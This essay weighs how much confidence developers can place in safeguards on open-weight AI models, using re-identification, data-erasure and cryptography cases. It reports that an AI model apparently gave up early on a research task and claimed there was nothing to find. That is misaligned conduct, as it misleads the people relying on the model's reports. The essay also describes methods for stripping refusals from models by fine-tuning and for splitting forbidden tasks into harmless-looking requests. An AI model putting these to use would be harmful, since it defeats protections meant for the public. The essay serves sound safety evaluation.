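The rewritten filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the questions used in training, but closed a little over half the gap on new questions. The slowed version of the unfiltered model did about as badly on new questions as the original filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from its training data.

The paper's introduction concludes from this that the tamper resistance in Deep Ignorance was an artifact of how the developers happened to write the model's weights. The results don't support so strong a conclusion. Accuracy on the training questions partly reflects memorization, so the new questions are the better measure, and on those the rewritten model was still 6 points behind. With only 100 questions and three runs, that difference could be chance, but so could part of the improvement. The attack was also much shorter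 than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps and used exam questions instead of scientific papers, so it cannot show how the rewritten model would have held up in the original test.

It does show that the form of the released weights can affect how resistant a model looks. An attacker can choose whichever equivalent form learns fastest, so a test that tries only the released form may overestimate how much training an attacker needs to recover the dangerous knowledge. Qi and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated attacks that developers had run only once.

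Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion about Deep Ignorance to these runs and this budget. They describe their general result as a limit on what zero information can certify by itself, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". Filtering may still slow an attacker, but a guarantee would need a proof about how fast the model can learn in any equivalent form the attacker chooses.

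## What the record of failures can and cannot prove about AI safeguards

The histories of redaction, anonymization and published totals suggest a general argument against trusting AI safeguards:

1. People have reversed many transformations that publishers called irreversible.
2. The usual causes were content left in the release, short candidate sets, outside information, and several releases that gave away more together than separately.
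3. AI safeguards share those causes.
4. So a claim that nobody can undo an AI safeguard deserves little confidence.

Statement 1 is true, but it leaves out how many redactions and anonymizations worked. Newspapers don't report on a redaction that kept a name hidden. A collection of well-known cases would therefore consist almost entirely of failures, whether publishers failed one time in two or one time in a thousand.

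### How often anonymization fails

In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) tried to measure how often anonymization fails. They screened more than 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that had re-identified real people. On average, the attackers identified 26% of the records, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 47.8%. For health data, the average was 34%, with an interval from 0% to 74.4%.

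These averages are a poor guide to anyone's risk. Eleven of the studies reported how many records the attackers started with, and the method gave those 11 almost equal weight. An attack that identified 18 of 20 cancer patients therefore counted about as much as one that identified 2,400 of 4.4 million people. Adding up the records instead gives roughly 11,000 identified out of 5.2 million, or 0.2%. But that figure is no better a guide, because some attackers stopped after a single success. Sweeney looked up only the governor in a file of 135,000 patients, so her result doesn't show how many others she could have found.

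The review also left out any study that had identified nobody, so a complete failure could not lower the average. El Emam and colleagues give other reasons the published attacks may be unrepresentative. People are less likely to attack data that looks well protected, and editors may find a failed attack dull. Both would make the published average too high. But some successful attacks may also go unreported, because someone who identifies people for profit has good reason to keep quiet. The review repeats an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. The researchers calculated that 23 unpublished studies with a 10% success rate would lower the average significantly, and they thought it plausible that enough such studies existed.

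Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that the publisher had de-identified to a recognized standard. In one, researchers matched a sample of UK census records with a household survey and got 219 unique matches, of which the statistics office confirmed eight. In the other, the US health department tested the Safe Harbor rule on health data, and the attack had a success rate of 0.013%. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge how well de-identification works.

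The researchers had a stake in the question, since all four did consulting work on de-identification. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company, which the review had not disclosed. This doesn't change the counts, which anyone can check against the original studies, but it is a reason to be careful with later summaries. *De-Identification* (El Emam and Arbuckle) cites the same review as evidence that good practice ensures a very small risk, a much stronger conclusion than the review itself reached from two tests.

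A report defending de-identification had pointed out that the attack on Netflix's data confidently identified only two of about 480,000 subscribers. In *No silver bullet* (2014), Narayanan and Felten objected that the attack, which Narayanan had carried out with Shmatikov, was a proof of concept and was never meant to measure a rate. They wrote that if someone makes a video of a car's security system being hacked, it would be wrong to take comfort in thieves having so far hacked only one car in a million. El Emam and Arbuckle replied that curing one patient with a drug doesn't show that the drug will cure everyone.

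Each comparison fits some of the cases. As with the car, a method that recovers the text from one badly redacted PDF will work on every PDF with the same fault. But matching patients to newspaper stories works only for patients whose illness was reported in a newspaper, so one success is little evidence that the other patients can be identified.

The two sides also disagreed about the insurance claims of 113,000 patients, which a company released for a competition with a $3 million prize. El Emam's team had removed the identifying details and estimated that an attacker had less than a 1% chance of identifying a patient. The organizers hired Narayanan to attack the data before the release, and he put the share of patients at risk as high as 12.5%, because about a quarter of them had seven or more diagnosis codes and roughly half of those would be unique to someone who knew seven of their codes.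 El Emam and Arbuckle call it unrealistic to assume an attacker would know that many, since most patients don't know their own codes, and add that Narayanan's attack identified nobody. Narayanan agreed that the data were about as well protected as they could be for a public release, and that no large public database of medical visits seemed to be available for matching.

Both estimates can be correct, because they assume the attacker has different outside information. El Emam's team assumed, for example, that an attacker would not know whether a patient's heart attack came before or after a broken arm, which a relative would know. Narayanan and Felten conclude that such percentages are at best weak lower bounds on the risk. That seems right when the attacker is close to the patient, but too harsh when a publisher wants to know what a stranger with a marketing database could do.

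### What newer studies add

Later reviews have not produced a reliable overall success rate for re-identification attacks. Aguelal and Palmieri, in *De-Anonymization of Health Data*, found 17 studies since 2010 with measured results and warn that researchers underreport failed attacks. Success rates commonly fell as datasets grew. In one study that matched DNA to photographs of faces, the rate was 80% for small groups and below 20% for groups of more than 100. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, searched the literature up to November 2024 and found so few attempts on patient data that they had to include other kinds of data.

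Commissioned attacks should be less skewed towards success, because an organization that pays for one wants to know the result either way (though it may not publish an embarrassing one). *Review of Commissioned Re-identification Attacks*, by Branson, Good and colleagues, again including El Emam, collected tests of data that publishers had de-identified to a known standard. Most attempts to match whole datasets had very low success rates. One attempt on British census records produced 2,234 matches that the statistics office could check, and only 51 were right. In another test, 18 volunteers tried to find people in British census tables. They made more than 50 claims, nearly all about people they knew, and most of the claims were wrong.

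Attacks on chosen individuals did much better. Researchers who picked 50 people from a British labour survey identified 12% of them using the web alone and 28% when they also used a commercial database. In a survey of household spending, adding one field, a neighbourhood code that an expert can derive from a postcode, raised confirmed matches from 2 to 18.

Safe Harbor's very low rate of 0.013% depends on which fields the attackers used. The earlier test used only basic facts about the patients, such as age and sex. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tested data from a study of household pollution, redacted to at least the Safe Harbor standard. They bought a property tax register for $35 and matched it to the data using details of the houses, such as the number of rooms. They correctly named eight of the 32 participants in one neighbourhood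 (25%). When the data gave only a 10- or 20-year range for each birth year, they named one. A neighbourhood of 32 participants is an unusually easy target, so 25% is not a general rate either.

Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, searched hospital data for people named in local news stories. In versions redacted to the Safe Harbor standard, they found unique matches for 3.2% of the named people in Maine and 10.6% in Vermont. They also describe another reason successful attacks may go unreported. Many states make buyers of hospital data promise not to identify anyone, so a buyer who discovers a weakness risks a penalty for mentioning it.

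So statement 1 does not give a failure rate that anyone could apply to AI. The studies do support statement 2. Attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows more, the list of candidates is shorter, or the publisher leaves in an additional informative field.

### Transformations that held

If those causes explain the failures, a transformation without them should resist reversal. Encryption with a random key is the best example. If the key is as long as the message and never reused, the encryption meets Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy, and no later discovery can change that. Most modern encryption uses much shorter keys, so a faster way of finding them could still break it. But attackers have often found it easier to avoid the encryption than to break it. Gutmann's *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* (1996) starts from this observation and examines one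 way around encryption, which is to recover data that the owner believed erased.

A magnetic disk stores each bit as a magnetized spot, and overwriting a bit may leave a faint trace of the old value. Gutmann described ways to recover overwritten data and ways to make recovery harder. Many people concluded that they had to overwrite a disk 35 times. Gutmann later explained that the 35 passes cover many generations of disk technology, so nobody needs all of them. He added that a few passes of random data are the best anyone can do on a modern drive.

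Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar tested the fear in a 2008 paper, which Wright summarizes in SANS's *Overwriting Hard Drive Data*. On a modern drive, their best reading got a little over 56% of the overwritten bits right, when tossing a coin would get 50%. A character usually takes eight bits, so the chance of recovering a whole character was about

$$0.56^8 \approx 1\%,$$

compared with 0.4% from coin tosses. For ten characters in a row it was about one in $10^{20}$.

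Klimov (2008), in *51% can be enough*, pointed out that a small advantage in reading each bit can add up across copies. A text editor that saves a backup every five minutes may leave dozens of old copies on the disk, and an attacker who could read them all could take the most common value for each bit. Accumulated releases pose the same danger. But if the errors are independent and each reading is right 56% of the time, the attacker needs about 370 copies to recover a given bit correctly 99% of the time, and has to know where the copies were.

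Other evidence supports Wright and colleagues. NBER's *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?* reports a search that found no laboratory claiming it could read overwritten data. *More on the recoverability of overwritten data* describes hiring three data recovery companies, none of which could restore a drive overwritten once with zeroes. It also quotes the 2006 edition of NIST's guidelines, which said that for most drives made after 2001, one overwrite protects even against a laboratory attack. Gutmann himself, in a later note quoted in TechRepublic's *Disk wiping and data forensics*, put the chance of finding a small erased file on a modern drive at close to zero. A secret agency might still have a better method. But the evidence for overwriting is much stronger than the nine quiet years of The Intercept's cropped page, because people tried to recover overwritten data and measured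 how little was left.

The disk also shows that leftover content does not always make reversal possible, because the trace has to be strong enough for someone to read with the resources they have.

### The same causes in AI models

AI safeguards most resemble the redactions that failed because the content was still in the release. Safety fine-tuning leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, and Deeb and Roger's retraining recovered most of the pretraining facts that a model had supposedly unlearned. With filtered pretraining, by contrast, a good filter leaves the model close to guessing on the hardest questions, so there is little to recover.

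An attacker who wants a missing surname can test every name in a list. This kind of guessing matters less for AI safeguards, at least for the knowledge itself, because someone who wants a working laboratory procedure faces far more possible texts and may need a laboratory to find out which ones work. But the list of attacks to try can be short. Hossain and colleagues tried only 40 variations of each kind of tampering, and it takes minutes to check whether a model still refuses a request.

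Outside information helps an attacker at least as much with a model as with a dataset. The attacker can train the model on scientific papers or, without any training, paste a passage from one into the prompt.

There is less evidence on the combined effect of multiple releases. Meta published versions of Llama 3 from before and after safety fine-tuning, so a user refused by the fine-tuned version can switch to the other. With hosted models, an attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests, as Li did to identify the scientists in Anthropic's interviews. But no study comparable to the census reconstruction has measured how much an attacker can get from several models together.

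Statement 3 is therefore mostly true of safety fine-tuning and unlearning applied to a finished model, and only partly true of filtering. For the first two there is also direct evidence, which is better than any comparison with redaction. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models and reported the results for all of them, so their findings do not depend on which failures became famous. Some selection remains, since they could test only published models and defences.

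The usual excuse for failed anonymization, that the publisher could have used better methods, is also less convincing for AI safeguards. *De-identification guideline* (2020) reviewed 60 re-identified datasets and found that, in most cases, better methods already in the literature might have prevented the attack. El Emam and Arbuckle say the same of New York's taxi data, where the city used a poor form of hashing. The defences that failed against Hossain and colleagues' attacks came from the research literature and were run with their developers' recommended settings, so a developer who wants to do better has to invent something new.

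### Differences between data and models

A guess at a redacted name is either right or wrong, but an attack on an AI safeguard can recover part of a capability, and the share it recovers is a poor measure of harm. A model that has regained half its score on a biology test may be useless for a dangerous task, or it may supply exactly the step that someone was missing. Many different answers may also serve the attacker equally well, including some the original model would never have given.

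An attacker can add new knowledge to a model, as the retraining of filtered models showed, but not to a redacted page. The claim that nobody can make a model dangerous again is therefore literally false for any open-weight model that can learn the subject. Developers can truthfully make claims only about the resources an attacker would need.

The harm from a failed safeguard depends on what else is available. A patient's diagnosis may exist only in the hospital's file, so a leak would cause all of the harm. If people can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, removing them from a second model adds almost no harm. Safeguards matter most on the first model to have a new dangerous ability, which is also the model that outsiders have had the least time to test. Old anonymized records become easier to identify as outside information accumulates. Old models also become easier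 to attack, but attackers have less reason to target them once better models are available.

Finally, every copy of an open-weight model is the same, so a method that removes a safeguard from one copy works on all of them, as in Narayanan and Felten's example of the car. El Emam and Arbuckle were right that identifying one patient does not expose the others, but that is because each patient has a different history.

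Statement 4 therefore needs narrowing. Claims that nobody can undo safety fine-tuning or unlearning in an open-weight model deserve little confidence, mainly because researchers have undone so many of these safeguards in direct tests. The older failures show where to look for weaknesses in a new kind of safeguard that nobody has attacked, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is to have one. None of this evidence shows how much damage would follow if the safeguard failed.

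### Claims that a sceptic can lose

Sceptics can make a mistake of their own. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that one successful attack can prove a system insecure, but no observation can prove it secure. It follows that nothing can refute someone who calls a system insecure, unless they say by when it will fail. Let $F(t)$ mean that the system fails at time $t$. The prediction

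$$F(t) \text{ for some } t$$

survives any number of uneventful years, because the failure may still be to come. The prediction

$$F(t) \text{ for some } t \le T$$

is wrong if date $T$ passes without a failure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, mentions having used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident. By most official advice that password was insecure, but the advice never said what would happen to it or when.

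Removing a safeguard proves that someone can remove it, but a hundred failed attempts do not disprove this if the next attacker may always have more money or a better idea. Herley criticizes phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" because nobody can show that the attacker in a test was motivated enough.

The same problem affects claims that a precaution is necessary. To refute one, someone would have to find a system that is secure without the precaution, and no observation can show that a system is secure. The list of necessary precautions can therefore grow as new attacks appear, but no evidence can shorten it. Herley's example is the rule that every account needs its own password. For 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, a user would have to memorize 4,525 bits (4,000 for the passwords and 525 for which one belongs to which account), which is like learning the first 1,362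 digits of pi. Separate passwords are enough to stop a theft at one site from affecting another, but people treated them as necessary and so required users to do something impossible.

Demanding that developers release only models with filtered pretraining could go wrong in the same way. Comparing harm from filtered and unfiltered models might not show whether the demand is justified, because a precaution can be worthwhile even if nobody has needed it yet. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. Herley's solution is to state when the precaution should make a visible difference. A researcher can test a filter this way by attacking a filtered and an unfiltered model with the same data and budget. If the attack succeeds equally fast on both, the filter has not slowed it.

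Even a mathematical proof would not let developers avoid all this. Herley and van Oorschot stress in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a proof follows from its assumptions, and that only observation can show how well those assumptions fit the world. Mironov's rounding attack could therefore break differential privacy without finding any error in its proof.

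Herley's argument implies that a sceptic of a safeguard should give the developer a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, the sceptic might predict that, by the end of June 2027, an outside team with $1,000 of computing and only public documents will bring a protected model within five points of an unprotected one on a named test. The developer can predict that no such team will. If teams make a serious attempt and none succeeds by the deadline, the sceptic was wrong about that budget and would need new evidence to make the same claim about $10,000. Herley's argument still allows people to distrust a safeguard that no one has broken. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so caution can be reasonable without proof of danger.

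## How to set and state confidence in a safeguard

A prediction with a deadline will eventually show who was right about a safeguard, but a developer has to decide earlier whether to release a model, using the evidence available at the time. Some kinds of evidence deserve much more weight than others.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The table ranks the usual grounds for confidence, best first, with the strongest wording that each can support.

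| Ground | What it leaves open | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Proof under stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold and the software matches the proof | "Impossible if ..." |
| Reduction to a long-studied hard problem | Whether the problem is really hard, and how closely the system's security depends on it | "About as hard as ..." |
| Survival of independent, adaptive attacks | Attacks nobody tried, larger budgets, later methods | "Withstood these teams, with this budget, up to this date" |
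| Survival of the developer's own tests | All of that, plus attacks the developer overlooked or had no wish to find | "Withstood our tests" |
| No test | Everything | "Untested" |

A proof establishes only what its theorem states. Rosati and colleagues' one-weight model provably held no information about the right answers, but it learned them in a single step.

A reduction shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve some other problem. If mathematicians have tried for decades to solve that problem and failed, that is evidence that the system is secure. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, gives examples of how this reasoning can mislead in encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Sometimes the reduction is loose, and the system is much easier to break than the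 problem is to solve. Bernstein found such a gap in a scheme called FrodoKEM. If people sent $2^{40}$ encrypted messages to one key, a large but feasible attack could decrypt one of them.

Sometimes the theorem applies only to a bigger system than the one people use. Supporters of ML-KEM, a US standard for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, cite a theorem that nobody has proved for lattices with as few as 10,000 dimensions, and ML-KEM uses at most 1,024. Its reference software also needed three rounds of emergency patches because its running time could leak secrets, a problem that no theorem about the design would have revealed. These examples come from a post Bernstein wrote to oppose a proposal to use ML-KEM without an older scheme beside it, so they are one-sided, but they are specific enough to check.

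The case for ranking proofs and reductions highest rests on logic, and nobody seems to have confirmed it by counting failures. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, notes that one influential argument for "provable security" supports it with anecdotes. An opposing survey lists many "provably secure" systems that failed, but doesn't count failures among systems without proofs.

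No published safeguard in a large language model has either of the top two grounds for confidence, so in practice the choice is among the other three. Attackers are independent if they gain nothing when the safeguard holds. They are adaptive if they know how it works and change their approach when an attack fails. Developers can also attack their own work adaptively, but their results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues found that, in the published tests of four well-known defences, each developer had used a different combination of measures.

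### How far a failed attack should lower the estimate

Let $p$ be the probability, before any testing, that someone with a stated budget could reverse a safeguard. Let $d$ be the chance that one attempt would reveal this if it were true. A reversible safeguard survives $n$ independent attempts with probability $(1-d)^n$, and an irreversible one always survives. After $n$ failures, Bayes' rule gives

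$$P(\text{reversible} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{p(1-d)^n}{p(1-d)^n + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose $p = 0.8$, a fairly generous starting point for a new defence against fine-tuning, since all seven that Hossain and colleagues added to models failed. Suppose also that $d = 0.3$ and that five independent attempts to undo the safeguard fail. A reversible safeguard would survive all five with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, so the formula gives $0.134 / 0.334$, or about 0.40.

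If the five attempts share one method, they may all fail for the same reason. Counting them as one attempt lowers the estimate only to about 0.74. Most sets of attacks should count as more than one attempt but fewer than their full number. For example, the 20 similar attacks in TAR's biological tests should count as far fewer than 20.

The result depends heavily on $d$, which reports of failed attacks rarely give. The table starts from $p = 0.8$.

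| Chance that one attempt reveals the weakness | After 1 failure | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

Ten weak attempts therefore provide less evidence than one strong attempt. A tester can estimate $d$ by having the same attackers work, without hints, on safeguards that others have already managed to remove. If they remove three out of ten, 0.3 is a reasonable estimate of $d$ for a safeguard of similar difficulty.

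An attempt may also fail because the attacker hardly tried. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes asking an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model would not engage with the problem, and it reported finding nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher sent several messages telling it to keep looking, it found a way to make the best attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack is still far from practical. It would have been badly misleading to count the first runs as serious attempts that failed.

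The starting value $p$ should come from a group of similar safeguards that includes the ones that held. One such group in cryptography is the 69 complete proposals for quantum-resistant encryption and signature schemes that the US standards agency, NIST, published in 2017. According to Bernstein, researchers broke 20 of them, or 29%, during the first round. He warns that the true failure rate could be much higher, since that figure counts only published attacks.

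We cannot estimate $p$ from a list of safeguards that nobody has broken yet. As Bernstein points out, any process that discards broken schemes will appear to have a perfect record when it makes its selection. For example, NIST advanced a scheme called SIKE to its fourth round a few weeks before researchers broke it completely, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

One verified success ends the calculation, because it shows that someone with that budget can reverse the safeguard.

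### Three hundred failures in a row

Developers sometimes report many quick trials instead of a few long attacks. If each trial succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of seeing no success in $N$ trials is $(1-r)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to $-3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 trials produce no success, the success rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. With a higher rate, so long a run of failures would happen less than one time in 20.

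The rule works when future attempts resemble the trials. Suppose a developer randomly picks 300 of the customers who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, and none of their models loses its refusals. The developer can then say that ordinary fine-tuning probably removes refusals by accident for fewer than 1% of such customers.

Attackers choose their attempts deliberately. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets a model to answer harmful requests. A test of 300 random phrasings would miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it for others. When Lu and colleagues retested an image generator, ordinary prompts rarely brought back the supposedly erased concept, but inputs chosen to recover it usually did.

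### Two years of review and sixty hours of attack

The formula also assumes that attackers do not get better. The signature scheme HAWK shows what happens when they do. A signature scheme lets people check that a message came from whoever holds a secret key, and HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of a competition (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Anthropic says HAWK survived two years of expert review.

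The reviewers had already identified where HAWK might fail. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in its lattice could halve its security in bits. They wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security, and nobody knew of a usable symmetry.

Claude Mythos Preview found an attack about a year later. It worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not a lattice expert. The attack needed no new branch of mathematics, and Saarinen (2026) notes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients.

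Anthropic says the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. More precisely, it roughly halves the size of the lattice problem an attacker must solve. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that attacking the smaller proposed version now takes $2^{108}$ basic operations instead of $2^{150}$, and attacking the larger takes $2^{182}$ instead of $2^{288}$. For the smaller version, that is about four trillion times fewer operations, but still far more than anyone can perform. They recovered a key only from a deliberately weak version the designers had provided as a challenge.

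No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack harmed no users. Its designers withdrew it from the competition on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the result. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive.

HAWK had security proofs, but they relied on a problem few people had studied. Saarinen observes that the proofs became more rigorous over time while their assumptions became less clean. NIST had asked for more analysis of those assumptions when it advanced the scheme. A reduction to a new problem gives people something precise to attack, but it provides little confidence until they have tried to solve that problem and failed.

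Reports of successful attacks need checking too. In June 2026 four researchers published an attack on HAWK that they thought might be far more damaging if four unproved assumptions held. Saarinen implemented it with the help of AI models. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on the smallest version tested and failed in all 51 trials on a version twice the size. Those 51 failures prove very little, because by the rule of three they show only that the success rate is probably below about 6%, and the rate on the smaller version was already just 0.7%. Better evidence came from a quantity that largely determines how many tries the attack needs. It rose from about 242 to about 87,330 between the two sizes, much faster than the researchers had assumed.

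A small change to the earlier example shows how better attackers affect the estimate. Suppose again that a safeguard has an 80% chance of being reversible, but only half of that comes from weaknesses that today's methods could find. The other half comes from weaknesses that only later methods will reveal. Five independent failures with $d = 0.3$ are evidence only about the first kind. The chance that the safeguard will prove reversible is then

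$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7^5 + 0.4}{0.4 \times 0.7^5 + 0.4 + 0.2} \approx 0.70,$$

instead of 0.40. Further failures with today's methods can never bring it below two-thirds. This matters most for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot respond to later methods after release.

Old safeguards therefore need new tests when attackers' tools improve. AES did better than HAWK: a much stronger attacker than earlier ones tried it and came nowhere near breaking the full cipher. That is good evidence for AES, and better than another year without new attacks would have been.

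A more recent case shows how to describe a change in confidence. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released a theoretical quantum attack on some problems of the kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related signature standard. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the 21 cryptographers of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), limited its conclusion to the present and to those standards. The group said that the new attack needs far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. But it also expects the attack to improve, and does not know whether improvements will make the standards easier to break.

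Anthropic tried to turn the method into a practical attack and failed, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). The company still called ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest standards available, but said it was less confident that this kind of lattice would hold up over time. Calling the standards "secure" without giving a time period would hide that the finding hardly affects a claim about next year but weakens one about the next 30 years.

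CIRG also asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. A reader needs that information to estimate $n$ and $d$.

### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A developer can make a release depend less on these estimates by assuming that the safeguards will fail and measuring what the model can do without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this at OpenAI before it released gpt-oss-120b, and reported the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

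OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The tests also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

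The team first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in each field. For biology, they gave it a web browser and expert material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges.

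The released version scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the tampered version scored above the human expert baseline. Testing the released version alone would have shown only that it refused. The tampered version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

In biology, the tampered model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the High level. Training on hacking challenges produced no clear improvement. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the tampered model did not reach the High level in either field.

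The second question had a less definite answer. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the tampered model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than one leading rival. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models. They had not tampered with the rival models, so the comparison probably overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was.

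The tests also showed that one existing safeguard had little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved its use of several biology datasets in pretraining, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without this reduction. O'Brien and colleagues' much stricter filter did remove knowledge, so a developer that reports only that it "filtered the data" has told readers very little.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might have achieved more. Their training sets were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they did not put the filtered documents back. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since weak results supported a release it wanted to make. In the ranking above, this is still a developer's own test, although the developer used some of the best training methods available to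 make the model dangerous. Outsiders could repeat the attack only after the release made the weights public.

The findings also date from August 2025, and people will keep finding better ways to train and use the model. If each model is compared only with its rivals, a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, can reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

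If a model stays well below the dangerous level even after tampering, the decision to release it does not depend on the safeguard, and the developer need not call the safeguard permanent. If tampering would make the model dangerous, release is safe only if the safeguard holds, and a 40% chance that someone can reverse it is far too high.

### Rewriting "permanently removes dangerous knowledge"

Suppose a developer wants to say that unlearning "permanently removes dangerous knowledge" from an open-weight model. With suitable tests, it could instead make the following claim, which uses invented figures for illustration.

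> By 1 December 2026, four independent teams had tried to restore this model's knowledge of hazardous virology. Each had the weights, a full description of our method, any public documents it wanted and $20,000 of computing. The best attack raised the model's score on 500 unpublished questions to 44%. The same attack raised the score of a model that had never been trained on the material to 41%. Our model scored 72% before unlearning. We think there is a 75% chance that no outside team with these resources will raise its score above 50% by 1 December 2027. We did not test attacks that used unpublished laboratory records or put the missing material in the prompt.

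This version specifies the attacker's access, outside information and budget, as well as the target, baseline and period. It replaces "dangerous knowledge" with a test score, which covers less than readers want to know, but the teams could measure it. The questions are unpublished so that attackers can't train on them. If the developer can't afford to train a second large model without the material, it could run the comparison on smaller models and say so.

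With only 500 questions, the gap between 44% and 41% could easily be due to chance. The developer can therefore say that the teams detected no clear recovery, but not that there was none.

Stating the 75% lets readers check the developer's judgment. A single prediction proves little, but a developer who makes 20 such predictions at 75% should be right about 15 times. If only eight come true, readers will know to trust the next one less.

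The claim would also be refuted if a team reached 55% in June 2027 with these resources. The developer couldn't then recall the published weights, but it could withdraw the claim, and anyone relying on the claim would know to add other protection.

### Whether this much caution blocks useful safeguards

The method does not require a safeguard to be irreversible, though developers might object that few safeguards could pass such tests and that companies will not pay for protection with so many conditions attached. A safeguard that raises the cost of an attack from $50 to $5,000 will stop people who would spend $50 but not $5,000. DETER's 20-fold increase in the text needed to relearn medicine is a useful result if the developer claims a factor of 20, but a claim of permanence would be false.

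The developer of an open-weight model should state how much effort the first attacker would need to undo the safeguard, and admit that later attackers may need almost none. Delaying the first attack can still help, because it gives others time to prepare.

A narrower claim can also let people keep using a useful method. After Bernstein's attack on FrodoKEM, FrodoKEM's developers renamed the vulnerable version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and introduced a revised one. The attack needs a huge number of messages sent to one key, so the old version could still be safe with short-lived keys. The new name indicates that use, even if the developers wanted people to forget the old version, as the cr.yp.to blog suggests.

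Caution has drawbacks. HAWK had short signatures and ran quickly, and its full-size versions are still impractical to attack, yet nobody is now likely to adopt it. NIST could accept that loss because it had eight other candidates. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no better safeguard to switch to, so it should use the partial one it has and claim only the protection that tests have shown.
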